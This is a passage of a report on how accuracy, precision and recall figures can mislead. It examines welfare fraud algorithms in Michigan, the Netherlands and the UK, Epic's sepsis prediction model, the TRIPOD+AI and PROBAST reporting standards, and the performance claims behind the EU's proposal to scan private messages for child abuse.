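|---|---|---|
| Fraud | about 18,700 | 30% |
| Fraud or an innocent overpayment | at least 40,700 | at least 65% |

An agency that counted fraud and error together could have announced that about two-thirds of the alarms were correct. That would fairly describe a system for correcting payments, but Michigan imposed fraud penalties, which an innocent overpayment does not justify.

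The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's welfare system, routinely reports fraud and error together. *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, explains that the department divides the total into three categories of overpayment and one of underpayment. The department classes an overpayment as fraud only when it suspects fraudulent intent. Some of the other overpayments are caused by the government's own mistakes. *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a committee of MPs urged the department in February 2026 to do more about mistakes by its staff.

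Suppose an agency reviews 100 flagged claims and changes the payment in 37. Of those 37 claimants, 5 lied, 20 forgot to report something, 4 were affected by an official's mistake, and 8 were owed more money. The hit rate is 37%, but the precision for fraud is 5%. A newspaper that called the 100 people "suspected fraudsters" would be wrong about 95 of them.

The choice of what to predict also affects which people a model flags. A model trained to predict any incorrect payment will tend to give high scores to people whose earnings, rent or household often change. These people have more chances to make a mistake, but they may be no more likely than anyone else to cheat.

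### Fraud that nobody investigated

A fraud model learns from past cases whose outcomes, called labels, are known. An agency knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigated it, and investigators do not choose claims at random. This makes recall hard to measure. In a hypothetical example, an agency has 10,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent, and has investigated 1,000.

| | Investigated | Never investigated | All claims |
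|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claims the model flags | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| Recall | 80% | 10% | 38% |

The agency can see only the first column, so it would report 80% recall. The model does badly on the other claims because they involve kinds of fraud that investigators had not looked for. The base rate would also appear to be 20% instead of 5%, so precision measured on the investigated claims would be too high. If the agency investigates only the claims its model flags and retrains the model on the results, it will find 30 of the 300 frauds it had missed but may never discover the other 270.

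Investigating 1,000 of the 9,000 other claims at random would uncover about 33 frauds, enough to show that hundreds remained. Random checks would still miss any fraud that investigators could not recognise.

Several Dutch local authorities bought software that learned from known fraud cases. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that of 100 potential fraudsters the software had identified, half were cheating. With only 100 cases, the true precision could easily have been anywhere from 40% to 60%. Even an exact figure would not have shown how much fraud the software missed or how often ordinary checks found fraud.

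Rotterdam built its own model, which scored about 30,000 welfare recipients and helped officials choose whom to investigate. Some alarms led only to a check of documents such as bank statements. Lighthouse Reports found that others led to home visits, where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and that people sometimes lost their benefits over small errors. According to an article published by the Pulitzer Center, the city paused the system in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them.

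In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED reconstructed the model from files obtained from Rotterdam. In an account also published by the Pulitzer Center, they concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was "both inaccurate and unfair". The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The reconstruction showed how the model assigned its scores, but analysing a model cannot supply outcomes for people who were never investigated. The journalists' conclusion about accuracy is therefore not comparable with Michigan's 30%, which came from reopening the cases.

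Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a model for new welfare applications. According to the city's algorithm register, it used 15 data points and historical data to label an application "research-worthy" or not. An employee then checked the result. The stated aim, according to a Trouw report on the Pulitzer Center site, was to protect vulnerable citizens rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. Catching a mistake before the first payment can spare an applicant a debt later.

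The city tested Smart Check from April to July 2023 to see whether it was better for residents. The manager of the pilot phase thought promising early results had vindicated the approach, but the city abandoned the project. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) presents the project as evidence of how hard it is to develop fair algorithms. An alarm from Smart Check was correct if the application needed further investigation, so even perfect precision would not have meant that every flagged applicant was cheating.

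### The 64% hit rate for housing benefit reviews

In the UK, the gap between promise and result was clearest in housing benefit, which local councils pay to help people on low incomes with their rent. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a risk score in 16 councils, where staff reviewed claims the score ranked as high or medium risk. *A5/2020* (2020), a DWP circular to councils, reported that reviews changed the benefit in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk ones. The department concluded that the score was a "good predictor" of a change of circumstances and planned to fund 400,000 reviews a year at £21.43 each.

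The circular correctly described the target as a change of circumstances, which might be fraud, a forgotten pay rise or a change that entitled the claimant to more money. The department compared high-risk claims with medium-risk ones rather than with a random sample, which made the comparison less informative. The circular also reported that 75% of reviews had led to a change when councils used a much simpler rule, which selected self-employed people whose declared earnings had not changed for a year.

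After the pandemic delayed the programme, the department repeated the 64% figure in Department for Work and Pensions' *A9/2020* (2020) to justify a smaller relaunch. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later used freedom of information law to obtain the results, which The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported:

| Period | High-risk reviews that found a wrong payment |
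|---|---|
| 2019 pilot | 64% |
| 2020–21 | 37% |
| 2021–22 | 34% |
| 2022–23 | 37% |

Over three years, councils reviewed more than 200,000 people whose payments were correct, at a cost of about £4.4 million. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that reviews found fraud or error in one in three flagged cases, rather than the promised two in three.

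The score may not have been the only cause. The original plan required claimants to supply all their details again. Under the relaunch, councils were to examine the information they already held and seek evidence from the claimant "where it is possible to do so". A less thorough review would find fewer wrong payments even if the score were just as good. The 16 pilot councils may also have differed from the rest of the country, and a programme that needs hundreds of thousands of cases may have to include lower-ranked cases than a pilot does.

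The reviews still saved money, returning £2.71 for each pound spent in 2021–22, according to the department's figures. If every wrong payment was worth about the same, the reviews would have broken even at a hit rate of 12.5% (34% divided by 2.71). Reviewing medium-risk claims at the pilot's hit rate of 22% would also have made a profit of about 75p per pound spent. The savings show that the reviews were worth paying for, but not that the score was good at choosing claims.

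The Department for Work and Pensions eventually stopped requiring councils to follow the score. As most working-age claimants had moved to another benefit, its *A7/2025 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2025) funded 368,104 reviews to cover all standard claims by people of pension age. Councils could use local knowledge to decide the order of the reviews. The arrangement continued the next year under *A2/2026* (2026), and the department still sent out the scores.

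### Targeted reviews of Universal Credit

Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, has a much larger review programme. Under Targeted Case Review, agents examine existing claims, most of them chosen by simple rules that look for signs of error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) compared the programme's results with the department's expectations:

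| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 25,000 | 202,000 | 924,000 |
| Expected hit rate | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Actual hit rate | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Expected savings | £9 million | £115 million | £401 million |
| Actual savings | £14 million | £89 million | £478 million |

The savings in 2024–25 beat expectations because agents reviewed 25% more claims than planned. The average review saved about £517, less than the £544 expected. An official who saw only the total savings would not have known that the hit rate was falling, or that roughly 740,000 of the year's reviews had found nothing wrong.

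The auditors also noted that the department had found errors in 24% of a random sample of claims for its annual statistics. The targeted reviews had found errors in only 20%, apparently doing worse than random selection. The department reasonably replied that the two figures were not comparable, because it counted any error of 10p or more in the random sample but looked for larger ones in the targeted reviews. In its equality analysis, the department credited targeting with raising the share of claims found to be wrong by about 12 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the 24% unless it counted errors differently in the two exercises.

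Base rates depend just as much on definition. In the random sample, 24% of claims contained an error, while overpayments made up 9.7% of Universal Credit spending that year. Overpayments fell to 8.5% of spending the following year, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2026). Neither measure gives the share of claimants who commit fraud.

### "Three times more effective" than random checks

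Since May 2022 the department has also used a machine-learning model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, defends it as "around 3 times more effective at identifying fraud risk" than random selection. The department sends some randomly chosen requests to caseworkers along with the high-risk ones, and compares how often they refuse each. This is a much better comparison than the one for housing benefit, but it leaves out the precision, which depends on how common fraud is:

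| Fraud among random requests | Precision at three times that rate | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 66 |
| 2% | 6% | 16 |
| 7% | 21% | 4 |

The department estimated that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 cost between nothing and £60 million, or up to 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. This estimate covers only advances that people received, so the rate among all requests could be higher, but the range is too wide to tell which row is closest.

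The model's recall is almost unknown. It saved an estimated £4.4 million in its first three years, or about £1.5 million a year. Of the money that the department's other checks missed, the model caught about 2% if another £60 million a year was lost, and all of it if nothing else was lost.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, repeats the threefold comparison but gives no precision or recall. It withholds the number of requests screened and details of the training data, on the grounds that disclosure could help fraudsters. That argument is stronger for the model's inputs than for its precision, because knowing what share of its alarms are correct would not tell anyone how to avoid one.

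The National Audit Office repeated the figure of three times and attributed it to the department. It added that the department could not separate the cost of developing and running the model from its other spending on data analysis. The £4.4 million is therefore a gross saving. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* also raised the question of cost, and the claim that the model saves money remains unproven until that cost is known.

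The average can also hide differences between groups. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department nevertheless said in its annual report that the results raised no "immediate concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment. The 2025 assessment found that the model flagged older claimants more often than those aged 35 to 44, although its flags for older claimants were less often correct. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, with equal precision.

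A model can be equally precise for two groups and still wrongly flag people in one group more often. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 UK nationals and 100 of 1,000 non-UK nationals, and 20% of the flags are correct in both groups. It then wrongly flags 40 UK nationals and 80 non-UK nationals. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, accepted the department's assurance that nationality was not a risk factor in its model. Other information about a claim could still cause the difference in how often the two groups are flagged. The department promised to retrain the model.

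Four more models were in development in 2025. Three looked for undeclared partners, savings or self-employed earnings, and the fourth was meant to help detect incorrect Universal Credit claims. The department expected to decide in 2025–26 whether to use them.

### What happened after an alarm

The department defends its model by arguing that targeted checks find more fraud than random ones and that a caseworker always makes the decision. How far these arguments justify false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged.

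| System | Result of an alarm | Who decided | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, automatic findings | Fraud penalty | Computer | 15% (fraud) |
| MiDAS, referred cases | Fraud penalty if the investigator agreed | Investigator | 56% of findings (fraud) |
| Housing benefit score | Review of the claim | Council staff | 34–37% (any wrong payment) |
| Targeted Case Review | Review, with payments at risk if evidence was late | Agent | 20% (any wrong payment) |
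| Advances model | Payment paused for a check | Caseworker | About three times the random rate |

The defence works best for housing benefit. In 2021–22, 100 reviews cost about £2,140 and saved about £5,800. Even if the claimant's time and worry are valued at £20 for each of the 66 needless reviews, the total cost would be about £3,460, still less than the savings. A net-benefit calculation uses the same kind of comparison, and here it favours the reviews despite their disappointing hit rate.

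An ill or confused person who struggles to complete a review could lose money after a false alarm, even though the claim was correct. Universal Credit claimants have two weeks to provide evidence and may have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline, although agents can send reminders or pause a review. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells pensioners that being selected for a review does not mean they are under suspicion, but that the council will suspend their claim if they do not finish within a month. The Information Commissioner's Office found no evidence of harm to claimants when it examined algorithms at 11 councils, a small sample.

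Requests for advances that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved took a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. The median doesn't show the longest delays, which matter most to someone with no money for food. The department used to suspend Universal Credit claims routinely when its fraud detector flagged them, but The Guardian reported that the department had stopped by January 2024 after complaints from claimants and politicians.

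Outperforming random selection cannot justify an automatic penalty. If 1% of Michigan's claimants had committed fraud, the computer's findings, at 15% precision, would have been correct 15 times as often as random accusations, but 85 of every 100 people penalised would still have been wrongly accused.

Human decisions can also be wrong. Michigan's investigators handled more than 22,000 of the cases, and the agency later reversed 44% of their findings. The UK department guards better against caseworkers simply trusting the computer, because caseworkers see no risk score and do not know whether a request came from the model or the random sample. But the department counts an alarm as correct when a caseworker refuses the advance. If 15 of 100 flagged requests are fraudulent and caseworkers refuse those 15 plus 5 honest ones, the department records a precision of 20% instead of 15% because it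 counts the five mistaken refusals as correct alarms.

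## Reporting standards for prediction models, 2015–2026

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals, like welfare departments, often depend on a developer's own account of how well a predictor works. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in internal documents. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

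That year Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published what they described as the first independent test. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital raised an alarm at a score of 6 or higher, a threshold within the range Epic suggested. Their counts give this table:

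| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alarms for 18% of hospital stays. It caught 33% of sepsis cases (its recall), and 12% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Its accuracy works out to 79.6%, while never raising an alarm would have been 93.4% accurate. An alarm multiplied the odds of sepsis by only 1.9.

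Doctors had also recognised most of the 843 correctly flagged cases without the alarm. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alarm might have speeded up.

The University of Michigan's announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, described the model as "correctly sorting patients on their risk of sepsis just 63% of the time". This fairly describes an AUROC if "sorting" means ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it. But many readers would think the model classified 63% of patients correctly, when it classified nearly 80% correctly at the hospital's threshold.

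### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them.

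The timing of a score matters because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal definition at 2 p.m. A test that counts the 12:15 score would record a successful prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

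Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and it recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered recall below 33%. It could not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also denied that the model was secret because customers could see its formula and accuracy figures on their own systems, although outside researchers and the public could not.

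### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each health system could adjust using its own patients' records. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In a video meeting in February 2025, Epic staff told researchers that the model's AUROC had been 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

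In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's threshold to give 60% recall.

| Health system | AUROC | Base rate | Precision over the whole stay | Alarms per case of sepsis within 4 hours |
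|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 60 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 43 |

This time the outside results broadly agreed with the developer's, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% recall, the old version's precision had been 7% to 14%, which meant 6 to 13 false alarms for each true one. The update reduced that to between 3 and 7.

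The evaluation with the highest AUROC did not have the highest precision. An alarm raised the odds that a patient had sepsis about 15-fold at MetroHealth and about 5-fold in Oregon, but sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, so a larger share of their alarms was correct.

The last column looks much worse than the precision because every score above the threshold counts as an alarm there, and an alarm counts as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours. One patient can set off dozens of alarms. Hospitals can silence repeats for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions, but Wong, Currey and colleagues found that most of the remaining alarms were false.

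The 60% recall also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers recall there to about 42%.

The alarms were live during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. They did not test whether the alarms saved lives.

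### TRIPOD and TRIPOD+AI

Wong, Currey and colleagues reported the outcome, time horizon, threshold and number of events, and used the TRIPOD+AI checklist to write their paper. Its predecessor, TRIPOD, appeared in January 2015, after reviews had repeatedly found that papers on medical prediction models omitted basic information. TRIPOD had 22 main items and mostly concerned traditional statistical models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out the new checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement*. It has 27 main items, also covers machine learning, and replaces TRIPOD. About 200 researchers, clinicians, editors and others from 27 countries rated the draft items in the final survey round.

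Several items would help a reader question a headline figure:

| Question about the figure | What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report |
|---|---|
| What was the event, and over what period? | The outcome, the time horizon, and how and when they assessed it |
| How common was it? | The number of participants with and without the event |
| Did the developers alter the balance of events and non-events? | Why and how, and any recalibration afterwards |
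| Are the predicted risks right? | Every performance measure used and the reason for it, with calibration as one example |
| When does the system raise an alarm? | How they chose any threshold (new models only) |
| Did the test resemble the setting in which they built the model? | Differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors |
| How certain is the figure? | Confidence intervals, including for important subgroups |

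The first of these would have been the most useful for the original Epic sepsis model. Readers of a paper that followed it would have learned that the outcome came from billing codes and that the onset of sepsis was defined as the time a clinician responded.

The item on altered balance applies to models trained on equal numbers of events and non-events, such as Kessler and colleagues' suicide model. If 1% of patients have the event, the model's predicted odds are 99 times too high, and the developer can correct them by dividing by 99. A predicted risk of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99, or a risk of about 8%. Readers who don't know whether the developer made this correction cannot tell whether a reported risk of 90% means 90% or 8%.

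The threshold item surprisingly applies only to papers that develop a model, although a hospital would often look for the precision at a working threshold in a paper that tests an existing one. Wong, Otles and colleagues gave the threshold in their 2021 abstract, but no item in the 2024 checklist would explicitly have required it of a purely external test.

### A compliant abstract that leads with accuracy

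TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item list for abstracts, which busy officials are more likely to read than whole papers. Under this list, an abstract should state the outcome, the time horizon for forecasts, the performance measures used, the number of participants and events, and the results with confidence intervals. The list does not mention thresholds or precision.

The invented system from the start of this report screened 10,000 people, 200 of whom had the event. Its developers could meet every item on performance by naming accuracy as their measure and reporting 94.7%, with a confidence interval of 94.3% to 95.1%. They would not have to mention that about 75% of the alarms were false.

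The event count would still help. From it, the reader could work out that the base rate was 2%, so always predicting "no" would have been 98% accurate. The count also limits the possible precision. An accuracy of 94.7% means 530 errors. If all of them were false alarms, the system also raised 200 true alarms, for a precision of 27%. If 200 of them were missed events, the other 330 were false alarms and the precision was zero. The reader can therefore rule out any precision above 27%, and the true figure was 24.6%. Without the event count, 94.7% accuracy would be compatible with almost any precision.

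Collins and colleagues state that the checklist "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Authors must explain their choice of measures, but a poor choice does not breach the checklist. Collins, Moons and Van Calster worked on both the checklist and firmer guidance from 2024, in which Van Calster and colleagues recommended AUROC, calibration plots and net benefit and left out accuracy.

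### PROBAST and the risk of bias

A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI and still report a bad test. For example, developers may test a model on the same patients they used to build it and say so clearly, but the result will probably overstate the model's performance. Reviewers judge such problems with a different tool, PROBAST, which appeared in 2019. They answer 20 questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, then rate the risk of bias, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically too high or too low.

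*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the PROBAST tool to cover machine learning. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. It also addresses data leakage, in which information from the development data gets into the test. Reviewers also rate applicability. For example, the results of a sound test in intensive care may not apply to patients on an ordinary ward.

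A reader could use TRIPOD+AI to check whether Epic had disclosed the definition of sepsis behind its original figure, and PROBAST to judge whether that definition could have distorted the result. Neither tool would settle whether a hospital should use the model, since a study with a low risk of bias may reliably show that a model is of little use.

### Rules for language models

Collins and colleagues developed TRIPOD+AI without considering large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. TRIPOD-LLM followed in 2025 for medical studies that develop or test such models. STREAM, a separate standard, covers reports on dangerous-capability tests of AI models.

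Language models need additional rules partly because they can give different answers to the same input, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains, so a single accuracy figure may come from one lucky run. Developers also train these models on huge amounts of public text that may include the test questions. Readers therefore need to know the exact prompt, the model's settings and where the test data came from.

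Early reviews found much of this information missing. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted their prompting strategy and few shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a July 2026 review of eight studies, found that none gave its prompts in full and only one referred to TRIPOD-LLM.

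### Whether reporting improved

*More than half of the TRIPOD items are inadequately reported*, a conference paper by Heus, Damen and colleagues, shows that reporting was poor before 2015. In *TRIPOD statement*, Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020) checked whether reporting had changed in seven leading medical journals by comparing 32 papers from 2012–2014 with 38 from 2016–2017.

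The average paper reported 74% of the applicable items before TRIPOD and 76% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither papers that cited TRIPOD nor papers in journals that required it did better than other papers. The journal comparison is weak because the researchers used the journals' policies at the time of the study, which may have been stricter than those in force in 2016.

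After TRIPOD, the share of papers reporting calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the number using a measure of clinical usefulness, such as a decision curve, rose from two to seven. But the share giving measures such as recall and precision fell from 63% to 50%. TRIPOD may have had little to do with either trend, because the later papers were more often about predicting future illness than diagnosing a present one, and researchers in that field tend to report probabilities instead of yes-or-no results. Abstracts included everything TRIPOD asked for in about five papers (16%) before TRIPOD and three (8%) after.

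Shashwat Singh, an orthopaedic surgeon, made the largest comparison so far for TRIPOD+AI in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (2025). He checked 522 abstracts about AI models in his specialty, from the 18 months before and after the checklist appeared.

| The abstract gives | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
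| Number of events | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and no abstract met all the criteria he checked. Nearly every abstract had a headline figure, but most readers could not have worked out the base rate from it. One person did all the scoring, and the study may have come too early, since researchers had probably finished many of the later papers before they could have seen the new checklist.

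Reviews of whole papers have produced very different scores:

| Papers reviewed | Checklist | Items reported |
|---|---|---|
| 38 in leading journals, 2016–2017 | TRIPOD | 76% |
| 19 on recovery from spinal cord injury | TRIPOD | 74% (median) |
| 28 on sexual health in cancer patients | TRIPOD+AI | 60% |
| 7 on incontinence after childbirth | TRIPOD+AI | 59% |
| COVID-19, traditional models | TRIPOD | 38% |
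| COVID-19, machine-learning models | TRIPOD+AI | 28% |

The second to fourth rows come from *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* (June 2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) and *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* (August 2026). The August paper is among the most recent to use TRIPOD+AI. Another 2026 review scored models for fall-related injuries in the same way.

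The two COVID-19 rows are from Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*. Almost all of the 53 studies they reviewed came out in 2020 or 2021, so the machine-learning papers could not have followed TRIPOD+AI, which was published in 2024. The 28% describes how much those papers happened to report and is not evidence that the checklist failed.

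Scoring rules also explain part of the spread. Many items have several parts, and reviewers often give credit only if a paper reports all of them. If papers report each of four parts 80% of the time, independently, only 41% will get credit for the whole item. The incontinence review gave all seven papers full marks for their abstracts, while the COVID-19 review gave full marks to none. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues) has since provided a standard scoring tool with 136 separate elements, which should make later reviews easier to compare.

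The COVID-19 review also found that researchers who tested the 71 models on new patients omitted the AUROC or its equivalent for only 4 models, but omitted the recall for 39, more than half. Without the recall, a hospital could not tell what share of cases an alarm would catch, even if it knew how well the scores ranked patients.

Machine-learning papers seem especially weak on calibration. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, found no calibration measure for 494 of 522 models (95%). *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review of sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 of 75 studies gave an AUROC and 38 reported calibration. Calibration reporting was much more common in the second review, but the two reviews cover different fields, and the first counts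 models rather than studies.

### External validation in practice

One external test is seldom enough, as results for the Epic sepsis model show. Independent tests of its first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. With the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and Emory needed 37, so a threshold copied from one hospital could produce far too many or far too few alarms at another.

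Collins and colleagues repeat the field's saying that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model has only passed or failed particular tests in certain places and years. Its developers can truthfully call it "externally validated" after a single test.

Whittle, Legha and colleagues, in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (August 2026), reviewed 287 papers on cancer prediction models from June and July 2023. Only 89, or 31%, included an external validation, and just three tested an existing model without also developing a new one. In 78 of the 89, the researchers validated a model they had introduced in the same paper, so they had an interest in a good result.

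About a third of the tests only held out patients from a later period or another location in the original data. Of the 89 papers, 64% reported calibration and 37% reported clinical usefulness. In 31 papers the data came in clusters, such as separate hospitals, but none examined whether performance differed between centres or patient groups, which was the most important result for Epic's model.

### Overstated conclusions

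Complete reporting does not stop authors from claiming too much, a practice researchers call "spin". *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues) examined 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019. In 21 abstracts the authors recommended their model for daily practice, 20 times without external validation. Another 74 of 133 papers recommended clinical use in the main text, also without external validation. Only 13 of the 152 studies cited a reporting guideline.

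An overstated conclusion is harder to notice than a missing number. An abstract might give a correct AUROC of 0.90 and then conclude that the model "can help doctors identify patients at risk". A health official could reasonably take that as a finding, even if nobody has tested the model in another hospital. TRIPOD+AI includes items on interpreting results and discussing limitations, but no rule for when a recommendation is justified.

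### Who has to follow the standards

By 2020, *The BMJ*, *JAMA* and *PLOS Medicine* required authors to follow the relevant reporting guideline and submit a completed checklist, according to Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues. Most of the other leading journals they examined only encouraged this. Only 4 of the 53 COVID-19 studies appeared in journals that suggested TRIPOD to authors.

Including a completed checklist may not improve reporting much either. Five of the papers from 2016–2017 included one, and they reported 80% of items on average, only slightly more than the rest. Shashwat Singh cites evidence from other medical guidelines that checklists work better when editors enforce them, but nobody has yet shown this for TRIPOD+AI.

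Outside journals, following the guideline is voluntary. Collins and colleagues suggest that funders could recommend or mandate it, regulators could use it when reviewing medical software, and health professionals could check a model's details before buying it. Staff from the UK's medicines regulator and from NICE co-wrote the paper, but these steps are proposals and bind neither body. A year later Moons and colleagues described the use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated".

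TRIPOD+AI is intended partly for reports that accompany software, so a company could follow it in sales material. But Epic's first figures were in documents for customers, and researchers got those for the second version through a video call, so no journal editor could have asked for the missing details. Nor can an editor ask for details missing from a press release, a procurement paper or a minister's speech. A minister can quote the accuracy from a fully compliant paper and omit the event count without breaking any reporting rule. The guideline covers only healthcare, so it does not apply to welfare fraud models.

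A model can stay in use after an unfavourable test is published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

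## Scanning private messages for child abuse in the European Union, 2020–2026

Medical reporting guidelines do not cover the software that messaging companies use to detect child sexual abuse, even though the companies' figures for it became evidence for a European law. In May 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a regulation that would let national authorities order a service to search its users' messages. The searches would cover known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult befriends a child online to abuse them. Some companies were already searching voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, but this was not enough, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)209* (2022).

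The performance figures appeared in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal:

| Target | Figure | What it measures | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | At most 1 false alarm in 50 billion | False-positive rate | Testimony by a developer of the tool |
| New images | 99.9%, while finding 80% of abuse images | Precision, then recall | The seller's bench tests |
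| Grooming | "Around 90%" | Precision, under the name "accuracy" | None |
| Grooming | 88% | "Accuracy", undefined | Microsoft |

The Commission correctly called the 99.9% figure a precision rate in its annex. In the main text it called the figure an "accuracy rate", but explained that only 0.1% of flagged content would turn out to be legal. It also explained that the 90% figure for grooming meant that human reviewers reject about 10% of what the software flags. A careful reader could therefore work out that both figures measured precision.

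A later infographic from the European Commission (2023) omitted the explanation. It described tools for detecting new images and grooming, and said that "existing technologies" were up to 99.9% accurate. The only 99.9% figure in the impact assessment was for one company's image classifier at one alarm threshold, and it did not cover grooming detection.

### Matching known images and classifying new material

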